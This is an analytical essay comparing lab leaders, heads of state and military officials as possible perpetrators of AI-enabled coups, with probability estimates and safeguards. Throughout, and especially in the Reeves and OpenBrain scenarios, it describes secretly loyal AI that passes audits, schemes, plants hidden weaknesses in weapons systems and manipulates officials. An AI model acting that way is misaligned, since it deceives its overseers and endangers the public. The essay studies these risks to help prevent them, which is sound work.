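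Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before spontaneous scheming, in which an AI develops a goal and hides it without help. To scheme, an AI has to work out its situation by itself, including how to pass unfamiliar tests and when to act. A secretly loyal AI could have a million other AI systems work this out for it. Davidson compares this to the difference between what he could figure out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation could achieve with concerted research. If he is right, there may be a period in which a lab leader can build a secretly loyal AI with little reason to fear that it will scheme on its own.

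Filan still thought that a one-in-twenty chance of betrayal should be enough to deter a lab leader. To test that, let G be how much the leader would gain by ruling, L how much he would lose if AI took over, and p the chance that his AI is secretly disloyal. Ignoring the chance that the coup simply fails, it is worth attempting, from his point of view, if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

At Filan's figure of 5%, the leader should hold back only if he thinks an AI takeover would be more than 19 times as bad as ruling would be good. A leader who cares about his family or humanity might well think so, but one obsessed with power might not.

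Davidson's reply makes the deterrent weaker still. A company that is about to release a model widely has already accepted some risk that the model is misaligned, so only the extra risk from the coup should count against it. If the leader already faces a chance p₀ that AI will take over anyway, the condition becomes:

(1 − p) × G > (p − p₀) × L

If the risk of an AI takeover is 4% without the coup (p₀) and 5% with it, the coup's leader would hold back only if a takeover would be more than 95 times as bad as ruling would be good. Davidson admitted that teaching a model to deceive would make it better at deceiving, but he didn't see why it would make the model disloyal to the person teaching it.

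Filan pointed out that the plan also requires the leader to give the AI more power than he otherwise would have. Davidson hadn't considered this and thought it a good point. A plotter would want to get his AI into the army before his competitors got theirs in, since a coup would be much less certain to work if half the army used another company's systems. A leader too worried about misalignment to give his AI weapons would therefore also be too worried to stage the coup. Filan conceded that if the company was going to deploy its AI almost everywhere anyway, a little more deployment probably wouldn't be decisive.

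The risk of misalignment deters only people who know about it and take it seriously. Lab leaders presumably know more about their models' faults than presidents do, so it should deter them more. A president with openly loyal robots runs the same risk of betrayal, but he may have to rely on a lab's assurance that they are safe.

Finnveden, Davidson's co-author, argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The coup leader would have to trust AI to seize power for him, and he couldn't easily have people supervise it, because most people would oppose the coup. Finnveden added that if the AI did hand power to the leader, this would suggest that its developers had succeeded in aligning it. Another researcher doubted this, since a misaligned AI might keep using the leader for as long as he was useful. Finnveden accepted that, and wondered whether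 to call such a case a human takeover or an AI takeover.

The plot is dangerous to the plotter partly because he needs the AI to have exactly one goal, loyalty to him, and almost any error leaves him with an AI that serves something else. If alignment proves very difficult, fewer secret loyalties will work as intended, but just as many people may try to create them. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. By the first formula above, that bet is rational only for someone who thinks ruling would be more than nine times as good as an AI takeover would be bad. Probably few people think that, but it would take only one of the few people at the top of a lab to make the attempt.

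## Heads of state, lab leaders and military officials compared

Even a lab leader who is willing to risk relying on his AI's loyalty lacks the army and legal claim to rule that a president has, while a president lacks a frontier AI of his own. Davidson compared the two in the August 2025 AXRP interview and saw "things on both sides of the ledger".

He thought a lab leader could get exclusive access to advanced AI more easily than a head of state could. A company has its newest models to itself because it made them, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in how companies develop AI. But he thought a head of state could get loyal AI systems more easily, by asking for them in public and giving reasons for wanting them. A lab leader would have to build in the loyalty secretly and then get it into the hundreds of different systems an automated army is likely to use.

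The table extends the comparison to military officials. The first two columns mostly follow Davidson and Forethought, but the third involves more guesswork because they write much less about military officials.

| | Head of state | Lab leader | Military officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | Must demand it from companies or take over their work | Has it by default | May get it through security clearances |
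| Legal cover | Commands the armed forces by law | None outside the company | Command their own units, under the head of state |
| Need for secrecy | Low, since he can defend each step in public | High, perhaps for years | High until the coup begins |
| Technical difficulty | Low, since the AI only has to follow orders | High, since the loyalty must survive testing and spread | Depends on which AI the army already uses |
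| Control of force | Has formal command already | None until the state adopts his AI or he builds a force | Direct command of part of the forces |
| Exposure to rivals | Courts, legislature, opposition parties, voters | Other labs, auditors, the government | The head of state and other officers |

Whether a president or a lab leader is better placed to stage an AI-enabled coup depends partly on how many leading labs there are. Davidson thinks several leading labs would be in a weak position to refuse a government that wanted models without guardrails, and in 2025 he saw no explicit checks on such a demand. A lab with no close competitor could bargain harder, and its leader would have less to fear from other companies' audits, so a single dominant lab favours its leader unless the government takes it over. With three labs close together in late 2026, this factor favours the president.

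A lab leader has more time to prepare than a head of state. He could plant a loyalty to himself in his AI years before any army buys it, and Davidson points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the leader could then wait for the military to deploy it. A chief executive has no fixed term, but a president has to be in office when the military deploys robots, and an American president can win only two elections.

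The need for secrecy is a serious handicap for the lab leader, but companies have kept some surprising secrets. Davidson's example is Volkswagen, which wrote software that made its cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more on the road. The fraud was discovered and people went to prison, but it had required many engineers, whom an automated lab could do without.

A president who acts openly has no secret plot to expose, but opponents can see what he is doing and try to stop him. The legal route is also slow. Changing the US Constitution takes supermajorities in Congress and among the states, and because senators serve six-year terms, Davidson thinks even a very successful party would need a long time. Venezuela's government moved faster by setting up a new legislature of doubtful legality and pressuring the courts to accept it. Davidson also thinks a president might gain some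 power legally, then get the army to automate carelessly and use its robots to take the rest.

Private armies haven't been a good substitute for a state's own forces. Davidson couldn't think of any mercenaries who had taken over a country. Filan's nearest example was Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose private army marched towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up. A lab leader with privately built drones would face the same problem, unless the drones were so capable that the regular army's response didn't matter.

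A head of state and a lab leader could also work together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that an alliance between a political group and the company with the best AI would have the greatest chance of success, and Davidson agreed. Davidson thinks political legitimacy, money and superhuman AI labor each make the others more useful. A president could, for instance, choose not to enforce the law against a company building weapons. Some of the risk therefore comes from both kinds of leader acting together, and for that part it makes little sense to ask which is the more likely perpetrator.

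### How the risk factors combine

Forethought argues that singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access make one another more likely. A lab leader can use openly loyal AI to build a secret loyalty into the next models, and his exclusive access helps to hide it. The secretly loyal models can then increase his lead by doing their best work only for him. All of this happens inside his own company, so he doesn't need outsiders to cooperate until the state decides whether to use his AI.

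A head of state can manage with less. Davidson thinks openly loyal military systems alone could be enough, because a president wouldn't need brilliant advice to see how to use an army of obedient robots. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. A president would most obviously use it to get loyal systems adopted. Without them, a president would need something closer to science fiction, such as a weapons project that secretly surpassed the regular forces.

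Military officials may have loyal AI systems under their command or clearance to use the best hacking tools, but they don't usually train the models. Unlike lab leaders, they have no obvious way to use one advantage to gain another. In Forethought's scenario, the officers who take over the army's AI adviser rely only on exclusive access.

Links between the factors matter most for a plot that needs two of them at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab leader has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI and a 20% chance of building a secret loyalty that nobody finds. If the two are independent, the chance that he gets both is:

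0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

If a decisive lead would raise his chance of hiding the loyalty to 60%, the chance of both is:

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12%

A president who needs only openly loyal robots gains less from such links, so the reinforcement Forethought describes is more reason to worry about lab leaders than about presidents.

### The commander-in-chief argument

Heads of state have many legal powers that lab leaders don't, but they rarely use many of them because they don't have the staff. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to change that, for example by letting a leader enforce laws selectively against opponents. It is especially concerned about AI loyal to the leader in institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

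A president's most important legal claim is that he is commander-in-chief, so robot soldiers, like today's drones, should obey him. Filan added that the president personally controls the whole executive branch under the prominent unitary executive theory, but was unsure whether that includes the military. Davidson thought it might be completely legal under current law to program robot soldiers to follow the president's instructions.

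Davidson replied that such an army would go against the Constitution's intention, even if the wording might not forbid it. He thought a president who made the claim would be "on shaky ground".

A stronger reply is that the right to command an army doesn't include a right to unconditional obedience. Human soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders from their commander-in-chief, so robots that did the same would leave the president with all the authority he has now. The comparison with drones is also weak. A drone can follow orders blindly because its human operator is responsible for obeying the law, but a fully autonomous robot has no operator.

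A literal reading of the Constitution wouldn't clearly help the president either. Filan joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, since the text provides for an army and a navy but not an air force. Americans have extended the text to cover aircraft. A president who wants to extend his command to robots would have to explain why the limits on that command shouldn't also apply to them.

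The argument could still help a president who would lose in court. Filan pointed out that if the loyal robots were arguably legal, the people who resisted them might be the ones staging a coup. Opponents couldn't install their own AI in the robots, because the government would control the hardware. If AI had replaced the staff of a government agency, an opponent's AI could analyse the agency's work but would have no legal authority to act in its place.

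Opponents would therefore do better to act before the army deploys the robots. Wiblin noted that Congress has a significant say in military purchases and military law, and wouldn't want a president or a general to seize power. It could pass a law specifying whom the robots must obey. The whole argument comes from an interview, not a court ruling or legal study. Davidson lists the legal position of automated military systems and the people who buy them among the questions that need more research.

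### Why military officials come third

Military officials come last in Forethought's unranked list and get much less attention than the others in the AXRP interview. Filan mentioned military coups alongside executive and corporate ones, but he and Davidson then discussed only the other two at length. When Davidson estimated the risk for the United States, he mentioned a lab route and an executive route but not a military one.

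One reason to rank military officers lower is that the argument for the president's control of robots also puts him above every general, and another is that each officer commands only part of the force. Filan imagined an admiral who gets his robot soldiers to obey him instead of the president, but noted that several admirals would have to do this before everyone believed the coup had won. Davidson thought the people who buy the systems and set up their software were more likely to be in a position to do this than those who make strategic decisions in real time.

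Automation could also weaken generals, whose advantage, according to Singh, is their connections with other officers. If robots replace those officers, the connections become less useful, and power depends more on who decides whom the robots obey.

Officers are therefore probably most dangerous while automation is incomplete. In an army of human soldiers who all consult the same AI adviser, a general still has his connections, and controlling the adviser would give him even more influence over what everyone believes. Officers would also be well placed to stage a coup if robots obeyed their local commander and nobody had decided what the robots should do if that commander turned against the government.

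A foreign crisis would also help military officers seize power. In Forethought's scenario, the officers act because they believe the civilian government is about to do irreparable harm to national security. Officers would also rank higher in countries where the army has repeatedly overthrown governments. Davidson mostly discusses the United States, where soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution makes a military coup very difficult today.

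### Nathan Reeves and the company chief

Forethought wrote one scenario to show all three factors working together. In 2030, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single programme called Project Prometheus and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority to run it. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

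Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The army begins to deploy Reeves's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House, an order the generals can't countermand, and declares himself head of state.

Reeves is hard to place in the ranking. He is a lab leader, but the government gave him the lab, removed his competitors and then bought his products. A private lab leader would have to achieve all of that himself. The president in the story has the legal right to command the army, but that doesn't help him when the army's machines obey someone else. If the scenario is realistic, the job that poses the greatest risk of a coup may not exist yet, and a government would have to create it.

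Kastner's AI Futures Project story from October 2025 starts with a private company called OpenBrain. By July 2027, its chief executive expects superintelligence soon and fears that the government will then push him aside. In a note, Kastner cites the precedent of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb but lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. In August, the chief executive has an unrestricted AI model make the company's other models secretly loyal to him, but he puts off deciding whether to use them.

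The government later sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief's special access, but the loyalty is already in place. The committee listens to the compromised AI and helps persuade the president to give rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The heads of those companies demand an audit, which finds nothing. The Pentagon is wary of relying on the AI directly, so it asks the AI to design narrower systems for weapons, and the AI leaves hidden weaknesses in them.

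In 2028 a politician with close ties to the chief wins the presidency. The chief could stage a coup but doesn't need to, because he becomes an adviser and gradually takes over all the real decisions, like a shogun ruling on behalf of a Japanese emperor.

Kastner lists the assumptions that make this possible. The first two are that developers can give AI the goals they want and that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, and he admits there is some tension between them. He also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, though no company has one in late 2026. The last assumption is that the chief is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes, and Kastner leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is. He is assuming a motive, which Forethought's ranking does not estimate.

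A scenario can show that a route to power makes sense from beginning to end, and which conditions it depends on. If the rival companies' AI had been as good as OpenBrain's, for example, their audit might have worked. A scenario can't show how likely the route is. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story contains ten events, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that they all happen is:

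0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

A low probability for one exact story doesn't mean the outcome is unlikely, since a lab leader could reach it in other ways. When Kastner reposted the AI Futures Project story, he called it one of a few plausible stories that seemed about equally likely to him.

One reader of the AI Futures Project story doubted that subtle manipulation would be so effective, at least if the AI were less skilled at politics than the one in the story. The reader guessed that it could raise a chief's odds of becoming dictator at most tenfold, so odds of about 1 in 1,000 without secretly loyal AI would still be only about 1 in 100 with it. The reader had little confidence in this guess and allowed that shifting political power, for example by adjusting social media algorithms, might be much easier than it seems.

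Scenarios also can't establish which leader is the likelier perpetrator, because the author chooses the main character. In a comment on the AI Futures Project story, a reader asked for one version with the US president in place of the chief executive and another with two or three equally capable companies, only some of which have power-hungry leaders. Kastner had already noted that the person who takes over could be a head of state in the United States or China.

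A version with a president would need different assumptions. His AI could be openly loyal, so it would matter less whether anyone could detect hidden goals, and no single company would need a large lead. But he would have to stay in office until robots had replaced enough soldiers, and to defeat Congress and the courts in public.

### The 10% estimate

In the April 2025 interview on 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Davidson how likely a tiny group was to seize control of the United States. Davidson declined to give a percentage because any number would be made up, but he wasn't confident that it was below 1%. Wiblin thought it was a fair bit higher than 1%. Davidson said it probably wouldn't happen, because power is widely distributed today, people can see the danger coming, and nearly everyone has an interest in preventing it.

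By August he was willing to give Filan an estimate of 10%, about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself, though he called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a very small number of companies would build superintelligent AI and that the government could gain a lot of control over how they used it. If the government didn't, power would stay with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks.

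He then considered two steps that he thought had at most an even chance. A company leader would have to do something egregious, such as order a secret loyalty, before anyone made that too hard to do. The plan would also have to work. He suggested 40% for each step, which gives:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%

This is more than 10%, but it assumes that the earlier developments happen. If their combined probability were about 63%, the overall probability would be 10%. That fits his description of them as fairly likely, although he didn't do this calculation himself.

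As he talked, Davidson began to think the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from either a lab or the executive. If each route has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one coup is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19%

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. It leaves out the earlier developments and assumes that every step is equally likely.

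| Chance of each step | One route, two steps | One route, three steps | Two independent routes, two steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 60% | 36% | 21.6% | 59% |

Nobody has the evidence to say whether each step has a 30% or a 50% chance, yet a two-step route has a 9% chance at the lower figure and a 25% chance at the higher one. At 40% per step, adding a third step cuts the route's chance from 16% to 6.4%. Splitting the same events into more steps shouldn't change the result, but it will if people habitually give each new step a middling probability.

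The 19% also depends on the two routes being independent, but Davidson described them partly as alternatives: either the government takes control of the AI or the companies keep it. If the chance of a coup is 10% in each case, the overall chance is also 10%, whichever case is more likely.

His figures also can't show whether a president or a lab leader is more dangerous, because both of the steps he discussed concern a company leader. He never worked through the executive route, which doesn't need a secret loyalty, so using 10% for both routes assumes that they are equally likely.

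The AI Futures Project's estimate, published with Kastner's story in October 2025, covers only chief executives. Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. They thought the chance would be higher if it included small groups. Multiplying by the chance that AI doesn't take over removes the assumption about AI. The range becomes 1.8% to 18% with Davidson's 10% estimate for an AI takeover, or 1% to 10% if the chance of a takeover is 50%.

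Kastner adds that a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment proves so difficult that governments have to coordinate a slowdown to solve it. Officials would then probably be watching what happens inside the companies, which would make it harder for a chief executive to plot.

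## Safety researchers who order the actors differently

Davidson's 10% and the AI Futures Project's range don't show whether a president or a lab leader is the greater danger. Other people who expect very powerful AI have ranked the possible perpetrators explicitly, or have argued that much of the danger doesn't involve a coup. They agree with Forethought that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, but differ mainly because they give more weight to the power governments already have, or to slower changes in wealth and in what people know.

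### Amodei's order

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published an order of his own. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, and so one of the lab leaders in Forethought's ranking. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries most about actors who have the best access to AI, who start with the most political power, or who have a history of repression. In order of severity, he lists:

1. the Chinese Communist Party (CCP)
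2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

Amodei ranks the CCP first for three reasons. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it, its government is autocratic, and it has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome inside China.

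Amodei's reason for putting democracies second is close to Forethought's argument about human collaborators. American law limits what the army and intelligence agencies can do to the country's own population, but those limits work partly because many people have to carry out an order, and AI tools need very few operators. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

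The countries in third place don't build frontier models, but they host data centres, often for companies based in democracies, and could seize them and run the models for their own ends. AI companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many of the steps they would need to take to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

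Forethought ranks office-holders, while Amodei ranks organisations. His top three entries are all governments, so he in effect puts heads of state and their officials above lab leaders, whereas Forethought doesn't order these two groups. Access to AI can't explain his ordering, because a company that trains frontier models has more access than a country that could only confiscate them. He must be giving more weight to the power a state already has.

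Amodei's reason for ranking companies last is strong for some kinds of corporate coup but weak for others. A company that built its own drone army would be breaking the law and would struggle to hide it. In Forethought's secret loyalty scenario, though, the military buys and installs the company's systems, and nothing looks illegal until the coup begins. When Amodei discusses how a company might misuse its position, he gives the example of brainwashing its users and doesn't consider secret loyalties.

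Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies. He has an interest in ranking them low, since rules aimed at labs would bind his own. Refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools to the CCP, which he considers perhaps the most important measure, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. This doesn't make him wrong, and he asks for a lot of scrutiny of how AI companies are governed. But he would have had a motive to put companies last whatever he believed, so we can infer little about his views from where he ranks them. His warning about democratic governments is more informative, because Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

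The essay appeared on 26 January, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Anthropic has since taken the same line on China. In the bad outcome described in its policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI and the best models automate mass repression.

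*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues against putting the CCP first. Autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. A better test of whether a country threatens others is whether it is aggressive, and an autocracy may not be.

The objection applies to only one of Amodei's two fears. The other is that AI will let governments repress their own populations permanently, and for that fear, whether a government is autocratic is the right test. He argues that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still crush dissent at home, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

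Amodei's other fear is conquest. He argues that other countries could defend themselves only with comparable AI, and that a leading country might keep extending its lead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, since its AI might find a way to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. These arguments apply to any country with a large enough lead, and the United States is ahead. To rank China first for this risk, he needs a further reason to think that an autocracy would be more likely to use its lead. Davidson's argument that a country with many centres of power is less likely to dominate others would help him.

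### Whether a company could escape its own government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short Forethought note on what might happen after someone builds AGI, contains the clearest argument against fearing lab leaders the most. It deserves less weight than Forethought's reports because it is work in progress and its author didn't plan to take the research further.

The argument starts with the first project to build AGI. Someone has to decide who the AI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI then improves itself fast enough, the project will soon have superintelligence that nobody else has. The project might use it to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop rivals from building superintelligence. The project would then in effect be a world government, whether or not anyone had planned it.

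Three kinds of project could succeed: a private company, a single government, or a group of governments. The note's author thinks a company is the least likely to, because its government starts with far more hard power, meaning the ability to compel people by force. The government can also monitor the company and take it over, or threaten to, once it sees how powerful the company is getting.

No higher authority can do this to a government, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless they got access to the AI. A group of governments would be harder to stop because it would have more force of its own, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to oppose it.

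This is an order of likelihood, and the order of danger is different. The author argues that the prospect of a world government counts in favour of a project run by a coalition of democracies, partly because several governments could stop any one of them from turning it into an autocracy, but makes no claim that such a project would be best overall. On the risk of autocracy, a company would be much worse. Its AGI might answer to the chief executive alone, and even if it answered to the board as well, he might outwit the directors, collude with them or simply ignore them. To judge which project is likeliest to produce a dictator, we need two probabilities:

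P(one person rules) = P(the project comes to dominate) × P(one person controls it, if it does)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of dominating the world and, if it does, a 70% chance of being under one person's control. Suppose a democratic government's project has a 40% chance of dominating and, if it does, a 15% chance of ending up under one person. The overall chance that one person dominates the world is then 7% through the company and 6% through the government's project. A company can therefore be less likely than a government to dominate the world and still be as dangerous.

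The hard-power argument also depends on the government noticing in time. In *Tom Davidson*, Selcuk Gultasli's 2026 interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson gave a reason to doubt that it would. Outsiders can see a company building data centres, and people who live nearby may object, but they can't see it improving its algorithms on chips it already has. Davidson thinks such progress could compress ten years of advances into one, in what he calls a "secretive intelligence explosion". He put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50%. If it happens mostly in software, a government would have to learn about it from the company.

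Even a government that sees the danger needs forces that will obey it. Hard power protects a state from a company only while the company doesn't control the state's weapons, and secret loyalties would give it that control. The argument from hard power is therefore strongest before the army automates. It also suggests that a lab leader who wanted to rule the world would have to take over his own country first. If so, the note's low estimate for companies depends partly on a corporate coup at home failing, and Forethought's earlier report warned of such a coup.

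The author expects the government to step in if a private company gets to AGI first, and fears it would hastily set up its own project. That would remove the lab leader or make him a government employee. It would also put one person in charge of the only frontier project, with an army waiting to buy from it, which is the position Dr Nathan Reeves holds in Forethought's fictional scenario.

### Hadshar's shift to gradual concentration

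Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the 2025 report, now puts less emphasis on coups. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her for 80,000 Hours on 18 December 2025, a few months after Hadshar had rewritten its profile on the subject. Hadshar said her first draft of the profile had been about AI-enabled coups, but while writing it she noticed that she cared more about other ways a few people might gain power. She also thought "coup" was a "spicy" word that would set political camps against each other, when preventing the problem needs a broad coalition, so she deliberately chose a duller title.

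Her change of subject thus only partly reflects a change in her view of the risk. She still takes coups seriously, but says she and Davidson disagree about how central they are. She says Davidson also thinks wealth and public understanding matter, but she would have the next researcher spend more time on them than he would.

The 80,000 Hours profile describes three processes that could combine: seizures of power, economic forces, and "epistemic interference", which means anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and acting together. Its invented scenario needs no coup. In 2029 a company, Apex AI, automates its research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its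 main competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse if he blocks it, and he drops the idea. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their systems already draft most of its proposals and decide what its members read.

The economic argument extends Forethought's comparison with governments that live off oil and don't need their citizens' taxes. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because 30% isn't very much. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions might not protect democracy in a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI. A handful of countries isn't enough to show which explanation is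 right, and Hadshar doesn't claim that it is.

Hadshar has less evidence about public understanding, which the profile calls the least studied of the three processes. Qureshi raised a study, co-authored by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many assume. Hadshar replied that this may not last once people rely on AI to tell them what is going on, particularly judges and journalists, whose job is to check the powerful. She admits that AI could also make people better informed.

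Qureshi's main reason for doubt was that almost nobody, including most people who are powerful now, wants power to become so concentrated. Hadshar thinks opponents may fail to stop it anyway. A war or mass unemployment would distract them, secrecy would make it hard to tell ordinary lobbying from something permanent, and the winners might be rich enough to buy off everyone who owns shares.

She doesn't rank the people who might end up in charge, who could be executives, officials, or the committee of an international project. She also has no firm answer on whether a company or a government would be safer to trust with too much power. But her account does affect how lab leaders rank against heads of state. A company would need a very large and sudden lead in AI to secretly build a robot army, whereas a head of state could make military AI loyal to himself while several equal companies compete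 to supply him. Slower progress than Forethought expects would therefore lower the ranking of lab leaders, as close competition between labs already does, but not that of heads of state.

The gradual route also tends to put a group in power rather than one person. Lobbying, wealth and biased advice might leave a few hundred people in control of a country, but somebody would probably have to defeat the others deliberately to rule alone. People who fear a single dictator therefore have more reason to concentrate on coups than people who think an unaccountable elite would be almost as bad.

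### Where they really disagree

The table sets these analyses beside the report of April 2025.

| | Question asked | Actors placed highest | Factor weighted most | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, April 2025 | Who could use AI to seize a state? | Lab leaders, heads of state and military officials, in no order | Control of advanced AI and of whom it obeys | Past coups, forecasts, invented scenarios |
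| Amodei | Which large actors are the most serious threat if they use AI to seize or wield power? | The CCP, then democracies competitive in AI | Existing state power | China's present surveillance, and an argument about runaway leads |
| Forethought, January 2026 | Which kind of AGI project could end up governing the world? | Groups of governments, then single governments | Hard power | Reasoning alone |
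| Hadshar, for 80,000 Hours | How could a few people come to make every important decision? | A small elite in companies and governments, unranked | Wealth and public understanding, alongside coups | Resource-rich states, earlier economic revolutions, invented scenarios |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the differences in the first column. Amodei ranks the CCP first, but this doesn't contradict Forethought, because Davidson also thinks an executive coup is very likely in China. The CCP would hardly feature in a ranking of who might seize the United States. On that narrower question, Amodei would presumably rank the American government above any American company, and the note on world government supports the same order. Both are evidence for ranking heads of state above lab leaders, but the evidence is weak because Amodei is himself a lab leader and the note is unfinished.

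When researchers answer the same question, their one remaining disagreement is whether a company could overcome its own government. Amodei and the note both consider this unlikely because of the state's power. The 2025 report describes how a company might do it by getting the state to adopt secretly loyal AI. The answer depends mainly on how well a government could inspect the AI it buys and how far ahead the best lab will be at the time, neither of which anyone knows yet.

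Amodei and Davidson also differ over the United States. Both want democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to use the American lead to contain autocracies. Davidson told Gultasli that the lead endangers everyone else, since Britain and much of Europe would have the best AI only as long as Washington allowed it. He suggested that European countries might need to threaten to turn to China, or to demand a switch that could disable American data centres if the United States broke an agreement to share. This leverage would make them less vulnerable if one person seized the American government.

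### Whether the original authors have changed their order

Davidson did not revise the ranking in his interview with Gultasli. He said the people who misuse obedient AI "could be either governments or corporations". In his examples, a chief executive might direct millions of AI systems to help him gain political power, or a head of state might replace much of the civil service with AI that carries out any instruction. Davidson saw DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government's workforce and costs, as an early version of the second example. He mentioned a military ruler only in passing, as he had in 2025.

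His more recent work has been about countries more than office-holders. On 10 November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter published a conversation between him and Avi Parrack, a former colleague, about whether SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's rocket launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. The answers affect how much a coup in the United States would matter, but have little to do with who would stage one, except that a private company owns the rockets.

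Hadshar's profile comes closest to a revision by one of the original authors. She now treats coups as one part of the subject instead of its centre, but she does not rank either presidents or lab leaders above the other.

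## Safeguards against the people at the top of the ranking

The people whom safeguards most need to restrain are mostly the ones who would have to adopt them, and they have no obvious reason to limit their own power. A lab leader decides who can change his company's models and what its auditors see. A head of state appoints regulators and commands the army that buys the AI.

Forethought suggests that lab leaders and heads of state might agree to limits now because nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, and even a powerful person would lose if someone else did. That reason weakens once one lab or one president is clearly ahead. Davidson adds in the AXRP interview that a company hoping to sell AI to national security agencies needs a product that buyers can trust even if they think its staff are dishonest. This gives lab leaders a commercial motive to accept audits while their customers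 can still choose another supplier. A head of state has no customers, so other institutions would have to impose the limits.

### Whom each safeguard restrains

Forethought sorts safeguards into three classes: rules for how AI behaves and how governments use it, technical measures that enforce those rules, and measures that spread information, authority and access among several bodies. The table shows whom the main safeguards would restrain.

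| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Whom it mainly restrains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in a model spec | The lab | Anyone who uses the model | The lab can rewrite them |
| Terms in government contracts | The lab and the government | Heads of state and military officials | The government can buy from another lab |
| Limits on who commands military AI | The government or legislature | Heads of state and military officials | The executive may write or interpret them |
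| Audits, security and code review | The lab | Lab leaders and other insiders | The lab leader may exempt himself |
| Several suppliers of military AI | The government | Lab leaders | The suppliers may share a flaw or an owner |
| Sharing information and vetoes | Both | Lab leaders and heads of state | The recipients must be independent and able to act |

Rules range from company policies to laws, which are harder to adopt but also harder to repeal. Forethought's basic rule is that AI should obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. To constrain lab leaders, Forethought adds that AI systems that do a lab's research should refuse to help anyone evade the lab's security or build a secret loyalty into a model. A company's AI should also refuse to help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders.

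To guard against heads of state and generals, Forethought wants a rule that nobody may command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could keep its present chain of command and put each small group of robots under a different junior officer, so that a general could command them only through human subordinates. Or it could let large groups of robots act together but require several people to approve their orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. More speculatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human rebellion.

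Rules against preparing a coup are hard to write because the preparations can look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and some misuse shows only across many sessions. A researcher may have a good reason to build a secretly loyal model, such as testing whether auditors can catch it. Forethought suggests that labs could allow such work but log it and compare it with the person's official duties, or require several people to approve it. Projects that use more computing power would need more approvals.

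Technical enforcement has to work even against the chief executive. Davidson points out that labs' security work has focused on stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, but a plotter inside the lab would want to change them. Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work, and that at least two people review every piece of code.

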